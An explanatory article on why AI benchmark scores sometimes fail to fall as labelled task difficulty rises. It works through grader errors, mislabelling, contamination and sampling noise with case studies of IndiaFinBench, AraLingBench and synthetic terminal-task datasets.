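# When AI benchmark scores do not fall as tasks get harder, and how difficulty labels are checked

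## What a flat difficulty curve is and what can cause it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, and lawmakers have started to rely on them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act give benchmarks a role. Many benchmarks sort their tasks into easy, medium and hard, and a model should pass fewer of the hard tasks than of the easy ones. Often it does, but in some benchmarks the score barely changes as the tasks get harder, or even rises. The cause may be a fault in the difficulty labels, the tests or the scoring. It may also be a real property of the model, since tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for a model.

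An item is one task or question in a benchmark. The grader is whatever determines whether an answer passes. It may be a suite of software tests, a comparison with a stored string, a rubric, or a second model acting as judge. The pass rate is the share of attempts, or of items, that the grader marks as correct. A difficulty label is an item's difficulty rating, such as "hard" or an estimated time of two hours, and items with the same label form a tier. The difficulty curve plots pass rate against labelled difficulty. The curve is flat when it does not fall, and non-monotonic when it falls and then rises again.

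In *AIDABench* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, scores fall as tasks get harder, which is the pattern authors normally hope for. The benchmark ranks tasks by the number of key operations an expert would need: up to six for easy, seven to twelve for medium, and thirteen or more for hard. Given three tries at each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 84.3% of the easy tasks, 71.3% of the medium and 50.5% of the hard. The other ten models' scores also fell at each step, with the weakest model dropping from 64.4% on easy tasks to 12.4% on hard ones.

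### Why the curve should fall

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a given ability. The idea comes from psychological and educational testing, where professional standards define it as how well theory and research findings justify reading the scores in a particular way for a proposed use. Sireci and Benítez (2023), in *Evidence for Test Validation*, stress that under this definition a test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another, so validity is not a property of the test itself.

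In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the concept of construct validity to language models. They split a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and define construct validity as the degree to which the score supports claims about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Their 29 reviewers examined 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity.

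*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the requirement in two for agents, meaning models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the grader's verdict matches what the agent achieved. A benchmark can have either one without the other.

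A difficulty label is a prediction about how test-takers will do on an item, and pass rates can contradict it. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used questions about Indian financial regulation, states that accuracy should fall with each harder tier if the label tracked difficulty for models as intended.

Psychologists have long used such predictions to check their tests. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* (Loe, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that makes number puzzles (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and then?) from five hypothesised mental operations, one of which is noticing that two sequences alternate. Puzzles that need more operations, or more demanding ones, should be harder. When 570 people answered the puzzles, the operations accounted for 69% of the variation in measured difficulty. If they had accounted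 for none of it, the paper would have lost its main evidence that the puzzles call on those operations. The paper also says that subject experts often predict item difficulty badly, so benchmark labels based on an author's impression may be unreliable.

The prediction that scores fall as tasks get harder depends on several assumptions. The labels have to be right, the items have to require the ability being tested, the grader has to detect success, and whatever makes an item hard for the person or method that set the label has to make it hard for the model too. There must also be enough items at a suitable level of difficulty for a fall to show. A flat curve is therefore evidence that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but it does not show which.

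### The logistic success curve

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, gives the expected fall an exact form. The models estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together, from a table of passes and failures. In a common version the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the slope. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. The slope expresses discrimination, or how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers.

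Researchers now use the curve to evaluate AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies it to whole benchmarks, giving each model one capability number and each benchmark one difficulty number. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate items for how much of each ability they demand. They then plot a model's success against the demand level and define its ability as the level where the fitted curve crosses 50%.

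The formula shows why a sound benchmark can still give a flat result. If the slope is 1, easy items have difficulty −1 and hard items have difficulty +1, a model of ability 0 passes 73% of the easy items and 27% of the hard ones, a gap of 46 points. A model of ability 5 passes 99.8% and 98.2%, and a model of ability −5 passes 1.8% and 0.2%. The items and labels are the same in all three cases, but the gap is under two points for two of the models. The steepness of the fall at any point is a × P × (1 − P), which is greatest at a pass rate of 50% and approaches zero near 0% and 100%, which measurement specialists call the floor and the ceiling.

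A weak slope also flattens the curve, but near 50%. With a slope of a = 0.1, the model of ability 0 passes 52.5% of the easy items and 47.5% of the hard ones. Success on such items depends mostly on something other than the ability being measured. A flat line halfway up the chart must therefore have a cause other than a ceiling or floor.

A benchmark can also miss a fall in performance if it has too few items at the difficulties where the fall occurs. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a model's performance as a function of difficulty that a benchmark samples only where it has items. If the items cluster at a few levels and performance drops between those levels, or beyond the hardest items, the drop barely affects scores within the tiers. The paper proposes checking for this by measuring the largest gap between neighbouring items on the difficulty scale.

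### Free passes and forced failures

So far we have assumed that the grader is perfect and that every item requires the ability. But some items in a tier may be free passes, which a model passes whether or not it has the ability. An item is a free pass if its test accepts any output or if the model has memorised the answer. Other items may be forced failures, which either fail even a correct answer or have no solution as supplied. For example, an overspecified test requires details that the task never states, so it rejects some correct solutions.

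Let g be the share of free passes in the tier, f the share of forced failures, and p the model's true rate of success on the remaining items. The free passes contribute g to the pass rate, the forced failures contribute nothing, and the remaining share, 1 − g − f, contributes p times its size:

observed pass rate = g + (1 − g − f)p

If a model's true success rate is 0.9 on easy items and 0.4 on hard ones, a benchmark with no defects shows a gap of 50 points. If 80% of the items in both tiers are free passes, the easy tier scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 98% and the hard tier scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 88%. The gap shrinks to 10 points, and the result looks like that of a much stronger model. If 80% of the hard items but none of the easy ones are free passes, the scores are 90% and 88%, and the gap is only 2 points.

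Forced failures, which come from items that are impossible to pass, can also flatten the curve by lowering scores on easy tasks. If half of the easy items are impossible and the hard tier is sound, a model that would otherwise score 90% on the easy tier and 40% on the hard tier scores 45% and 40%.

When g and f are equal across tiers, the measured gap is (1 − g − f) times the true gap, so it can approach zero but cannot change sign. A curve that clearly rises must therefore have another cause, such as defects concentrated in particular tiers. This fits advice from Zhu and colleagues that agents that keep failing easy tasks may be facing impossible ones, and agents that succeed only on difficult tasks may have found a shortcut.

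Measurement theory has a term for part of this, "construct-irrelevant easiness". *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that Messick used it in 1995 for whatever makes items easier for some candidates who lack the skill. Guessing is a mild form. Blind guessing on a five-option multiple-choice question succeeds 20% of the time, so if the model in the example guesses on every question it would otherwise get wrong, its scores rise from 90% and 40% to 92% and 52%.

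The same algebra applies when a judging model errs at random. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers, the probability q₁ that it accepts a correct answer and the probability q₀ that it rejects a wrong one. The expected score is then (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), where θ is the true accuracy. Substituting g for 1 − q₀ and f for 1 − q₁ gives the tier formula again. In their running example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, which would turn true accuracies of 90% and 40% into expected scores of 84% and 54%. If a judge accepts every answer, the score is 100% whatever the true accuracy.

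These errors can be corrected if someone measures them. People grade a sample of the same answers, and comparing their grades with the judge's gives estimates of q₀ and q₁, which are then used to solve the equation for the true accuracy. The solution divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, so it magnifies any uncertainty as that number approaches zero. If the judge's verdicts hardly depend on correctness, the correction cannot recover the true accuracy.

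### Mislabelled items

Wrong labels flatten the curve even if every verdict is right. Take two tiers of equal size, and let a share m of the items in each belong in the other. The tier labelled easy now has a pass rate of (1 − m) × 0.9 + m × 0.4, and the tier labelled hard has (1 − m) × 0.4 + m × 0.9. Subtracting one from the other leaves

observed gap = (1 − 2m) × true gap

If a tenth of each tier is mislabelled, the 50-point gap in scores between the tiers shrinks to 40 points. If a quarter is mislabelled, it shrinks to 25. At one half, the labels carry no information about difficulty and the curve is flat. Beyond one half, scores rise with labelled difficulty.

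A grader that errs with probability m in both directions shrinks the gap between easy and hard items by the same factor as mislabelling a fraction m of the items, but it can also change the overall pass rate. Mislabelling a quarter of the items gives pass rates of 77.5% and 52.5%, which still average to the true overall rate of 65%, because swapping labels moves items between groups without changing any verdict. A grader that is wrong a quarter of the time gives 70% and 45%, which average 57.5%. The overall pass rate can therefore help to distinguish bad labels from bad verdicts, if people regrade enough answers to establish the true rate.

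Defects also compound, so faults that don't look disastrous on their own can together remove most of the gap between easy and hard items. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong and, within each labelled tier, 30% of both the truly easy and the truly hard items are free passes and 10% are forced failures. The wrong labels reduce the gap to 60% of its size, and the free passes and forced failures reduce it to 60% of that, so a gap of 50 points shrinks to 18.

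### Telling the causes apart

The table sets out the main candidates, with the observation that best separates each from the rest.

| Cause | What flattens the curve | Telling observation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Easy and hard items share a tier | Neither people's results nor models' results follow the labels |
| Leaked solutions | The model recalls answers from its training data | The pass rate drops on comparable new items |
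| Trivial tests | The grader accepts almost anything | An empty or deliberately wrong answer passes |
| Grading artefacts | The grader misreads genuine attempts | Expert regrading overturns verdicts, or a correct reference answer fails |
| Ceiling or floor | All items lie far below or far above the model's ability | The score is near 100% or 0%, and models of middling ability show a fall |
| Too few items | Chance hides the fall | The margin of error on the gap leaves room for a sizeable fall |
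| Real difference | The model finds other things hard than people do | People's results follow the labels, models' do not, and the verdicts survive regrading |

Trivial tests and leaked solutions can both let models pass items regardless of difficulty. A trivial test passes every model, including very weak ones, even when their answers are wrong, whereas a leaked solution gives a correct answer and helps only models trained on it. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items or their solutions in training data, and comparing results on older and newer problems is a good way to detect it. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 test of GPT-4 by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 regularly solved problems classed as easy that had appeared before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy problems that appeared later. A difference in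 difficulty between the old and new problems could explain some drop, but is unlikely to explain one from regular success to zero within the same class.

The quickest way to check for trivial tests is to run an agent that does no work. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service requests. Some of the requests are impossible by design, and an agent that changes nothing is counted as having refused them. The 38% pass rate directly measures g for an agent with no ability. If these unearned passes were spread evenly over two difficulty tiers, a true gap of 50 points between the tiers would shrink to 31.

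A person has to read the answers to find grading artefacts. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching, alone or with other metrics, and 21.1% required a structured output format, where a model can fail an easy item because of a misplaced bracket. They recommend testing format-following separately and checking whether failures are related to the intended ability or to something else.

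Sampling error can make a difficulty curve look flat, and it is easy to overlook. Suppose a model's true pass rates are 75% on easy items and 65% on hard ones. With 50 items in each tier, the hard tier will score at least as high as the easy tier about one time in six. With 500 items in each, that happens less than once in a thousand. Running the model again on the same items helps only in part. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) distinguishes measurement error, which comes from temporary conditions, from item-specific error, such as a confusing phrase in the question. Repeated runs average out measurement error but leave item-specific error in place. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

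Wrong labels and a real difference between people and models are the hardest causes to tell apart, because in both cases the models' results don't match the labels. A weak correlation alone doesn't show which is responsible. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), an audit of command-line tasks, found that labels set while the tasks were being generated correlated with pass rates at only −0.07 to −0.11, compared with −0.46 for human authors' ratings in another dataset. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared human-based measures, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, with difficulty estimated from the results of thousands of models. They found little or no positive correlation in most datasets and concluded that what is difficult for models differs from what is difficult for people. That is plausible,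 but school grade is itself a rough guide to what people find hard, so part of the mismatch may come from the measure.

Similar caution applies to *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), where models' success did not follow the steps of an educational scheme that ranks mental tasks from simple recall upwards. That order is an assumption about human learners, and confirming it requires human answers to the same questions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) has a better design for this purpose because its difficulty values come from field tests with real students. An item that students often fail and models nearly always pass is therefore good evidence of a real difference between them, once leaks and weak grading are ruled out.

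A falling curve also needs scrutiny. Zhou and colleagues describe how authors can make items harder by bundling. If one exercise contains ten simple additions and all ten must be right, many more test-takers will fail, though the arithmetic is no more advanced. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time will complete the set about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent. Labels that count steps, as in *AIDABench*, will tend to produce a fall for this reason alone. The fall is real and matters to anyone who needs long tasks done, but it may come more from small errors adding up than from any one step being difficult for the model.

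## IndiaFinBench and AraLingBench: labels assigned by the authors

Many benchmark authors set difficulty labels by their own judgment. *IndiaFinBench* (Pall, 2026), the source of the questions on Indian financial regulation mentioned above, uses a stated rule for its labels, and its scores by tier are public. Each of its 406 questions is labeled by the number of reasoning steps needed to answer it from a supplied passage. The 160 easy questions require a single fact. The 182 medium questions require combining several clauses or doing a calculation, and the 64 hard ones require following a rule through several legal documents or doing more complex arithmetic.

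Twelve models answered every question. The table shows their accuracy in each tier, with the models ordered from the steepest fall to the steepest rise. The last column is a test statistic, explained below. If the tiers did not differ, it would lie between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time.

| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | Trend (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 72.5 | 68.8 | −2.6 |
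| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5 | 89.0 | 84.4 | −1.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4 | 76.4 | 73.4 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82.5 | 74.7 | 81.2 | −0.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 82.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.0 | 79.7 | 73.4 | 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.4 | 76.9 | 76.6 | 0.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 76.2 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 82.5 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
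| Qwen3-32B | 81.9 | 87.9 | 87.5 | 1.4 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79.4 | 85.2 | 90.6 | 2.2 |

Accuracy fell from easy to medium questions and again from medium to hard for only three models, the two Gemini models and GPT-OSS 120B. LLaMA-3.3-70B scored 11.2 points higher on hard questions than on easy ones. Six other models also did better on hard questions, though Pall reports five in the text. Of the remaining two, GPT-OSS 20B did best on medium questions and Gemma 3 4B did worst on them. The average over all twelve models was almost the same at each level, at 80.1% on easy questions, 80.2% on medium and 80.1% on hard.

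Pall treats this as evidence about the labels and writes of "the label scheme's failure". Pall suggests that counting steps captures one kind of difficulty and misses another. Hard questions tend to spell out the chain of amendments the model has to follow, while medium questions often depend on one qualifying clause that is easy to overlook. The hard questions might then be easier for a model that handles long passages well.

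The scores give this explanation little support. If overlooked clauses made the medium questions unusually difficult, models should score lowest on them. Three models do, but five score highest on them.

A simpler possibility is that some labels are wrong by Pall's own rule. One question labelled hard asks for two amounts from a worked example of a bank's dividend limit, and both amounts appear in the supplied passage. Another, labelled medium, asks for the annual growth rate of the money supply, which is also given in the passage. Both questions need only a lookup, which is Pall's definition of an easy question. Two examples cannot show how common wrong labels are, but a second person could estimate that by relabelling a sample.

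The benchmark has too few human results to show whether the labels are wrong or people and models really do differ. One non-specialist answered 60 medium and hard questions and no easy ones. Pall also had a second annotator answer some of the questions, which checks the stored answers but not the difficulty labels.

### How much of the pattern could be chance

Pall reports that the label predicts difficulty for 3 of the 12 models, but chance may explain even those. Three tiers can be ordered in six ways, so if the tiers did not differ in difficulty, about one model in six, or two of the twelve, would still score lower at each step up in labelled difficulty. With tiers of these sizes the chance is closer to one in five, because the hard tier is small, so its score is the noisiest and tends to be the highest or lowest of the three. All six orders occur among the twelve models.

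Suppose the labels worked well, and true accuracy were 85% on easy questions, 80% on medium and 75% on hard. About two thirds of models, or eight in twelve, would then show a fall at both steps. A count of three is therefore more consistent with uninformative labels than with a steady fall of five points per tier.

The comparison is rough because all the models answered the same questions. If several of the 64 hard questions happen to be unusually easy, every model scores higher, so the results are not twelve independent tests.

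The steepest fall, that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, shows how much noise there is in a single model's curve. The standard error of a difference between two pass rates is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of items. With 83.1% of 160 easy questions and 68.8% of 64 hard ones, it comes to 6.5 points. The fall of about 14 points is 2.2 times that, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 points to 27. So even the steepest fall in the table is only just distinguishable from noise. The rise for LLaMA-3.3-70B is 2.3 standard errors, so anyone who takes the Gemini result as support for the labels has to take the LLaMA result as evidence against them.

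These standard errors are probably a little too small. The 406 questions come from only 34 documents, with 63 from a single document, and questions about the same document may be similarly difficult. When Pall accounted for this in comparing the models' overall scores, the number of model pairs that differed significantly fell from 36 to 29 out of 66.

A standard error also doesn't account for changes in how the models are run. The first version of the paper reported a much steeper fall for a model it listed as Gemma 4 E4B, from 82.5% on easy questions to 56.2% on hard ones, which is almost four standard errors. The revised version identifies the model as Gemma 3 4B and reports 81.2% on hard questions, so the clearest fall in the original results no longer appears. Pall also reran eleven of the models with a uniform limit on answer length, some of them through a different provider. Ten of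 the overall scores changed by no more than 4.2 points, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill's rose by 10.6.

### A trend test and the size of a tier

Checking whether scores fall at every step is a poor test, since it treats a drop of half a point like a drop of twenty. Comparing only the easy and hard tiers ignores the middle one, which in IndiaFinBench is the largest. The Cochran–Armitage test avoids both problems. It gives the tiers the scores 0, 1 and 2 and asks whether passes are concentrated towards one end:

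z = Σ xᵢ(rᵢ − nᵢp̄) / √( p̄(1 − p̄) [Σ nᵢxᵢ² − (Σ nᵢxᵢ)²/N] )

Here xᵢ is the score of tier i, nᵢ its number of items, rᵢ the number passed, p̄ the overall pass rate and N the total number of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 133 easy, 132 medium and 44 hard questions, so its weighted total is 132 + 2 × 44 = 220. If its overall pass rate of 76.1% applied in every tier, the expected total would be 235.9. The shortfall is 15.9 and the standard deviation is 6.05, which gives z = −2.6.

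That result is the most extreme of twelve, so it is less convincing than it would be if only one model had been tested. If the tiers did not differ, a single model would reach a z of 2.6 in either direction just under 1% of the time, but at least one of twelve independent models would do so about 10% of the time. LLaMA-3.3-70B is the only other model that passes the usual threshold of 1.96, and its trend is in the opposite direction.

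The same arithmetic shows how many items a tier needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap d between two tiers at the usual 5% significance level, each tier needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

items. For pass rates of 90% and 70%, that is about 60 items per tier. For 85% and 75% it is about 250, and for 82.5% and 77.5% about 1,000. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items.

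The smaller tier contributes most of the uncertainty when two tiers are compared. In the Gemini calculation, the 64 hard questions account for almost four fifths of the variance, so adding easy questions would do little to reduce it. IndiaFinBench's 160 easy and 64 hard questions give about the same precision as two tiers of 91 questions each. For a single model with accuracy near 80%, a comparison of the two tiers can reliably detect a gap of about 17 points but will often miss a smaller one.

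Averaging over models reduces the margin of error only to a limited extent, because models tend to fail the same questions. For the median pair of models in IndiaFinBench, both models failed 27% of the questions that at least one of them failed, compared with about 11% if their failures were unrelated. This overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between two models' results. It makes the margin of error on the average gap between easy and hard questions about 7 points, compared with 3 if the models' failures were unrelated. A logistic regression with a random effect for each question can test all the models together while accounting for the overlap.

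This supports a narrower version of Pall's reading. The average gap is zero, give or take 7 points or somewhat more, so scores do not fall with labelled difficulty by anything like the 30 points or more seen in *AIDABench*. Sixty-four hard questions are too few to show whether scores fall slightly or not at all. There is also no good evidence that scores rise with labelled difficulty, since the one clear rise is about as large as chance might produce in the most extreme of twelve models.

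### Task types, string matching and uninformative questions

Similar scores across the tiers could still hide a difference in difficulty, because the tiers may contain different mixes of tasks. IndiaFinBench has four types of task: interpreting a rule (174 questions), numerical reasoning (92), deciding whether two passages contradict each other (62) and working out the order or timing of events (78). The first version of the paper reported average accuracy of 91.0% on contradiction questions and 65.5% on numerical ones. Models will therefore score well on a tier with many contradiction questions, whatever its difficulty label.

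Part of that high score is easy to get. Contradiction questions need a yes or no, and the correct answer is "no" for 53 of the 62, so a model that always answered "no" would get 85.5% of them right.

Differences in the mix of question types also affect some models far more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.5% on contradictions and 48.9% on numerical questions. If the share of numerical questions were 20 percentage points higher in the hard tier than in the easy tier, and the share of contradictions 20 points lower, Gemini's score would drop by about 9 points even if neither type got harder. That is well over half of its observed fall. For LLaMA-3.3-70B, which scored 95.2% and 75.0%, the same difference in mix would lower the score by only 4 points.

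Pall does not break down the tiers by task type, but the released dataset labels each question with both, so other researchers can do so. They could compare tiers within each type, or use the Mantel extension of the trend test to combine those comparisons. Each type on its own has an average of only 16 hard questions, and a pass rate of 75% on 16 questions has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

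IndiaFinBench's grader first compares an answer with the stored one by matching text, then by approximate matching of words, and then by checking whether the two contain the same numbers. It marks many correct answers as wrong. Pall reviewed 100 rejected answers and found that 56% of those on numerical questions were correct, as were 52% on interpretation and 32% on timing, but none on contradictions. The grader also accepted only 43.8% of a second person's answers to 16 numerical questions, and Pall attributes the mismatches to formatting. Because the rate of these errors depends on the type of task, tiers with different mixes of task types would also have different rates of grading errors.

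Pall then had a judging model, phi4-mini, assess all the answers except those on contradictions. Average accuracy rose from 80% to 92%, and the ranking of models changed almost completely. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from tenth to first, with 21 failures instead of 97. Pall therefore calls Gemini's fall across the tiers an artefact of scoring. That is plausible, but the published scores by tier use string matching only, so they don't show how much Gemini's accuracy falls under the judge. After adjusting for task and model, Pall found no effect of answer length on the judge's corrections, so this problem differs from scoring that rewards length, which is discussed later.

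The judge, phi4-mini, also makes mistakes. Pall checked 174 answers on which it disagreed with another judging model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and sided with phi4-mini on only 43.1% of them. If phi4-mini is still more accurate than string matching, most models score near the maximum on this benchmark, which could make scores vary little with difficulty even if the labels are good.

All twelve models also got the same result on 148 of the 406 questions, so those questions do not separate the models. Every model must have passed at least 106 of them, because Gemini 2.5 Flash failed only 42 questions. If all 148 were passes spread evenly over the tiers, they would shrink any gap to 64% of its size on the remaining questions, and only about 41 hard questions would distinguish one model from another. Counting the questions that every model passed in each tier would be a simple test of the labels. If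 the labels track difficulty, these questions should be most common in the easy tier and least common in the hard one.

### AraLingBench: a dip in the middle

*AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem with its difficulty labels, which come from several people. It tests knowledge of Arabic with 150 multiple-choice questions, 30 each on grammar, morphology (how words are formed), spelling, reading comprehension and syntax (how sentences are built). Five specialists in Arabic linguistics wrote the questions. Three annotators then independently rated each one as easy, medium or hard, and the majority rating became its label, giving 50 easy, 74 medium and 26 hard questions.

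Majority voting reduces the influence of one person's odd ratings, but it cannot correct a mistake that all three annotators share. Zbib and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed. An earlier step may also have narrowed the range of difficulty. Native speakers without specialist training reviewed the draft questions, and the team kept only those that this group found sufficiently challenging. The easy tier therefore excludes the simplest draft questions.

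Across 35 models, median accuracy was 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium and 54% on hard. Zbib and colleagues suggest that hard questions may use constructions common in training data, while medium ones need the model to combine several pieces of information. They do not test this directly, and the rise from 50% to 54% is small. Each of the 26 hard questions is worth 3.8 points, so the rise amounts to about one more correct answer.

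AraLingBench's main example of a single model is Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 58.0% on easy questions, 50.0% on medium and 73.1% on hard. The jump from medium to hard is 23 points, with a standard error of 10.5, but among 35 models one jump that large could occur by chance. A trend test over all three tiers gives z = 0.9, which is no evidence of a rise. The best models, from the Yehia and ALLaM families, fell from about 76% on easy questions to 69% on hard ones. That drop is closer to the expected pattern, but its standard error is 11 points, so it is no better established than the rise.

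Many of the 35 models are variants of the same few systems, including several versions of Yehia-7B and of Qwen2.5-14B, so they don't provide 35 separate confirmations of the dip. Two of the Yehia versions have identical scores in all five subjects. If a group of related models answers a particular hard question correctly, the median can shift.

Guessing also narrows the score gap between difficulty tiers slightly. With three or four options per question, random answers would be right about 26% of the time, which would shrink a true gap of 20 points to about 15.

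Zbib and colleagues report that models can find hard morphology questions easier than medium ones, whereas their accuracy on syntax falls steadily from easy to hard. The labels may reflect difficulty for models in syntax but not in morphology, and pooling all five subjects would hide this difference. For example, if accuracy between two tiers fell from 60% to 40% on syntax and rose from 40% to 60% on morphology, the pooled score for equal numbers of questions would be 50% in both tiers.

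Pooling subjects can also hide a fall that occurs in every subject. Suppose a model's accuracy drops from 60% on the easy tier to 40% on the hard tier in syntax, and from 80% to 60% in spelling. If syntax makes up 80% of the easy tier and 20% of the hard tier, with spelling making up the rest, the pooled scores are 64% and 56%. The pooled score falls by only 8 points, although accuracy in each subject falls by 20. With a more uneven mix and a wider accuracy gap between the subjects, the pooled score could rise.

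There is some reason to treat syntax separately. It was the hardest subject, with a median score of about 48% and no model scoring above 60%. Models' syntax scores correlated only weakly with their scores in the other subjects (about 0.13 to 0.40), while grammar and morphology correlated at 0.83. These figures suggest that syntax draws on a partly different ability, and a single difficulty scale makes most sense when the items draw on the same ability.

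Even so, the contrast between syntax and morphology rests on very few questions. The benchmark has 26 hard questions across five subjects, an average of about five each, so one answer can change a subject's score on hard questions by about 20 points. The paper describes the two patterns but gives no accuracy figures by difficulty within each subject. Reliably detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in one model would require about 94 easy and 94 hard questions per subject. All five subjects would need about 940 questions, more than six times as many as the benchmark has now, not counting medium questions.

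## Synthetic terminal tasks: labels set by a language model

A language model can write tasks and label their difficulty far faster than people can. Much of this work concerns terminal tasks, in which an agent uses a command line to do things like repair a program or configure a web server. Each task has a written instruction, a self-contained software environment and a verifier, which is a set of automatic tests that grade the result. Training an agent takes thousands of these tasks, so developers build pipelines to generate them in bulk.

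*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that produced 13,565 tasks. For each task, the pipeline randomly picks values for nine properties, including subject area, programming language and complexity, and passes them to Gemini 3 Pro, which writes the task. Complexity has four levels, and the highest, "intricate", specifies 30 to 60 commands. The pipeline sets this label before the task is written, and the paper describes no step that checks whether the finished task matches it.

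*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.6 to turn existing material, such as questions and answers on Stack Overflow, into tasks. When the source is a single command, the prompt sets a target of a medium task with four to seven reasoning steps if the command's complexity score is 1 or 2 out of 5, and a hard task with eight or more if the score is higher. The paper's worked example, a Java program with two date-handling bugs, comes from a different kind of source. It is labelled "medium", although its plan lists 14 steps. Those steps include opening a folder and reading a file, which an agent can do together in one command, so the number of steps in a plan is a poor guide to difficulty.

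In a second stage, the model rewrites tasks to be harder or easier. For this stage, Shen and colleagues measured the result with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Scores fell on 60% of the 143 tasks rewritten to be harder, and the median share of tests passed fell from 83% to 69%. If rewriting had no effect, scores would still fall on about half of the tasks by chance, ignoring ties. The true baseline is probably above half, because the pipeline chose these tasks when the model had done well on them, and unusually good results tend not to repeat. Scores rose on 77% of the 505 tasks rewritten to be easier, but the same selection effect raises that figure too.

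A model's own difficulty labels may be inconsistent. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o wrote programming problems meant to be hard and then rated almost all of them medium.

### Rank correlation as a check on labels

In November 2026 Huang and colleagues published *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, the audit of command-line tasks mentioned earlier. One of its tests uses rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree. The tasks are put in order of labelled difficulty and again in order of pass rate, with tied tasks sharing an average rank. The rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties it equals

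ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a task's two ranks and n is the number of tasks. Identical orderings give +1, opposite orderings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Good difficulty labels should give a clearly negative value. Only the order matters, so nobody has to decide how much harder "hard" is than "medium".

The correlations quoted earlier are of this kind. They are −0.07 to −0.11 for labels set during generation, and −0.46 for the ratings Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives its own tasks. One synthetic dataset, FACET, labels every task "medium", so it has no ordering to test.

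If two tiers are the same size and no two tasks have the same pass rate, the chance that a randomly chosen hard task has a lower pass rate than a randomly chosen easy one is about 0.5 − 0.58ρ. This chance is 54% to 56% for the generated labels, barely above the 50% expected from random labels, and 77% for the human ratings.

Uneven tier sizes weaken the correlation more than coarse labels do. A perfect label with three equal tiers would still reach −0.94, so coarseness does not explain the low values. But if the hard tier contains 5% of the tasks, a label that picks out exactly the hardest 5% reaches only −0.38. In the synthetic datasets, the average pass rate drops mainly at the hardest level, which contains few tasks, so the labels may be more informative about the hardest tasks than the correlations suggest. In TMax, the dataset from the first pipeline, Gemini 3 Flash passed only one of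 the 59 tasks at the hardest level for which results are available, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved seven tasks from that level in the audit's sample.

The comparison with human ratings is also imperfect. The Terminal-Bench pass rates average 15 leaderboard entries, while those for each synthetic dataset come from one or two models and are therefore noisier, which weakens any correlation with the labels. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for its correlation runs from roughly −0.3 to −0.6. It is also the only one of the six datasets documented as having human-written labels. In TerminalWorld-Verified, which people reviewed, the labels in the task files did not correlate with pass rates.

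Human authors may have had better information too. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guideline by a Terminal-Bench reviewer, lists questions about difficulty, including how many leading agents a task's author tried. An author who has watched agents attempt a task has more evidence of its difficulty than is available to a model that labels the task before anyone has run it.

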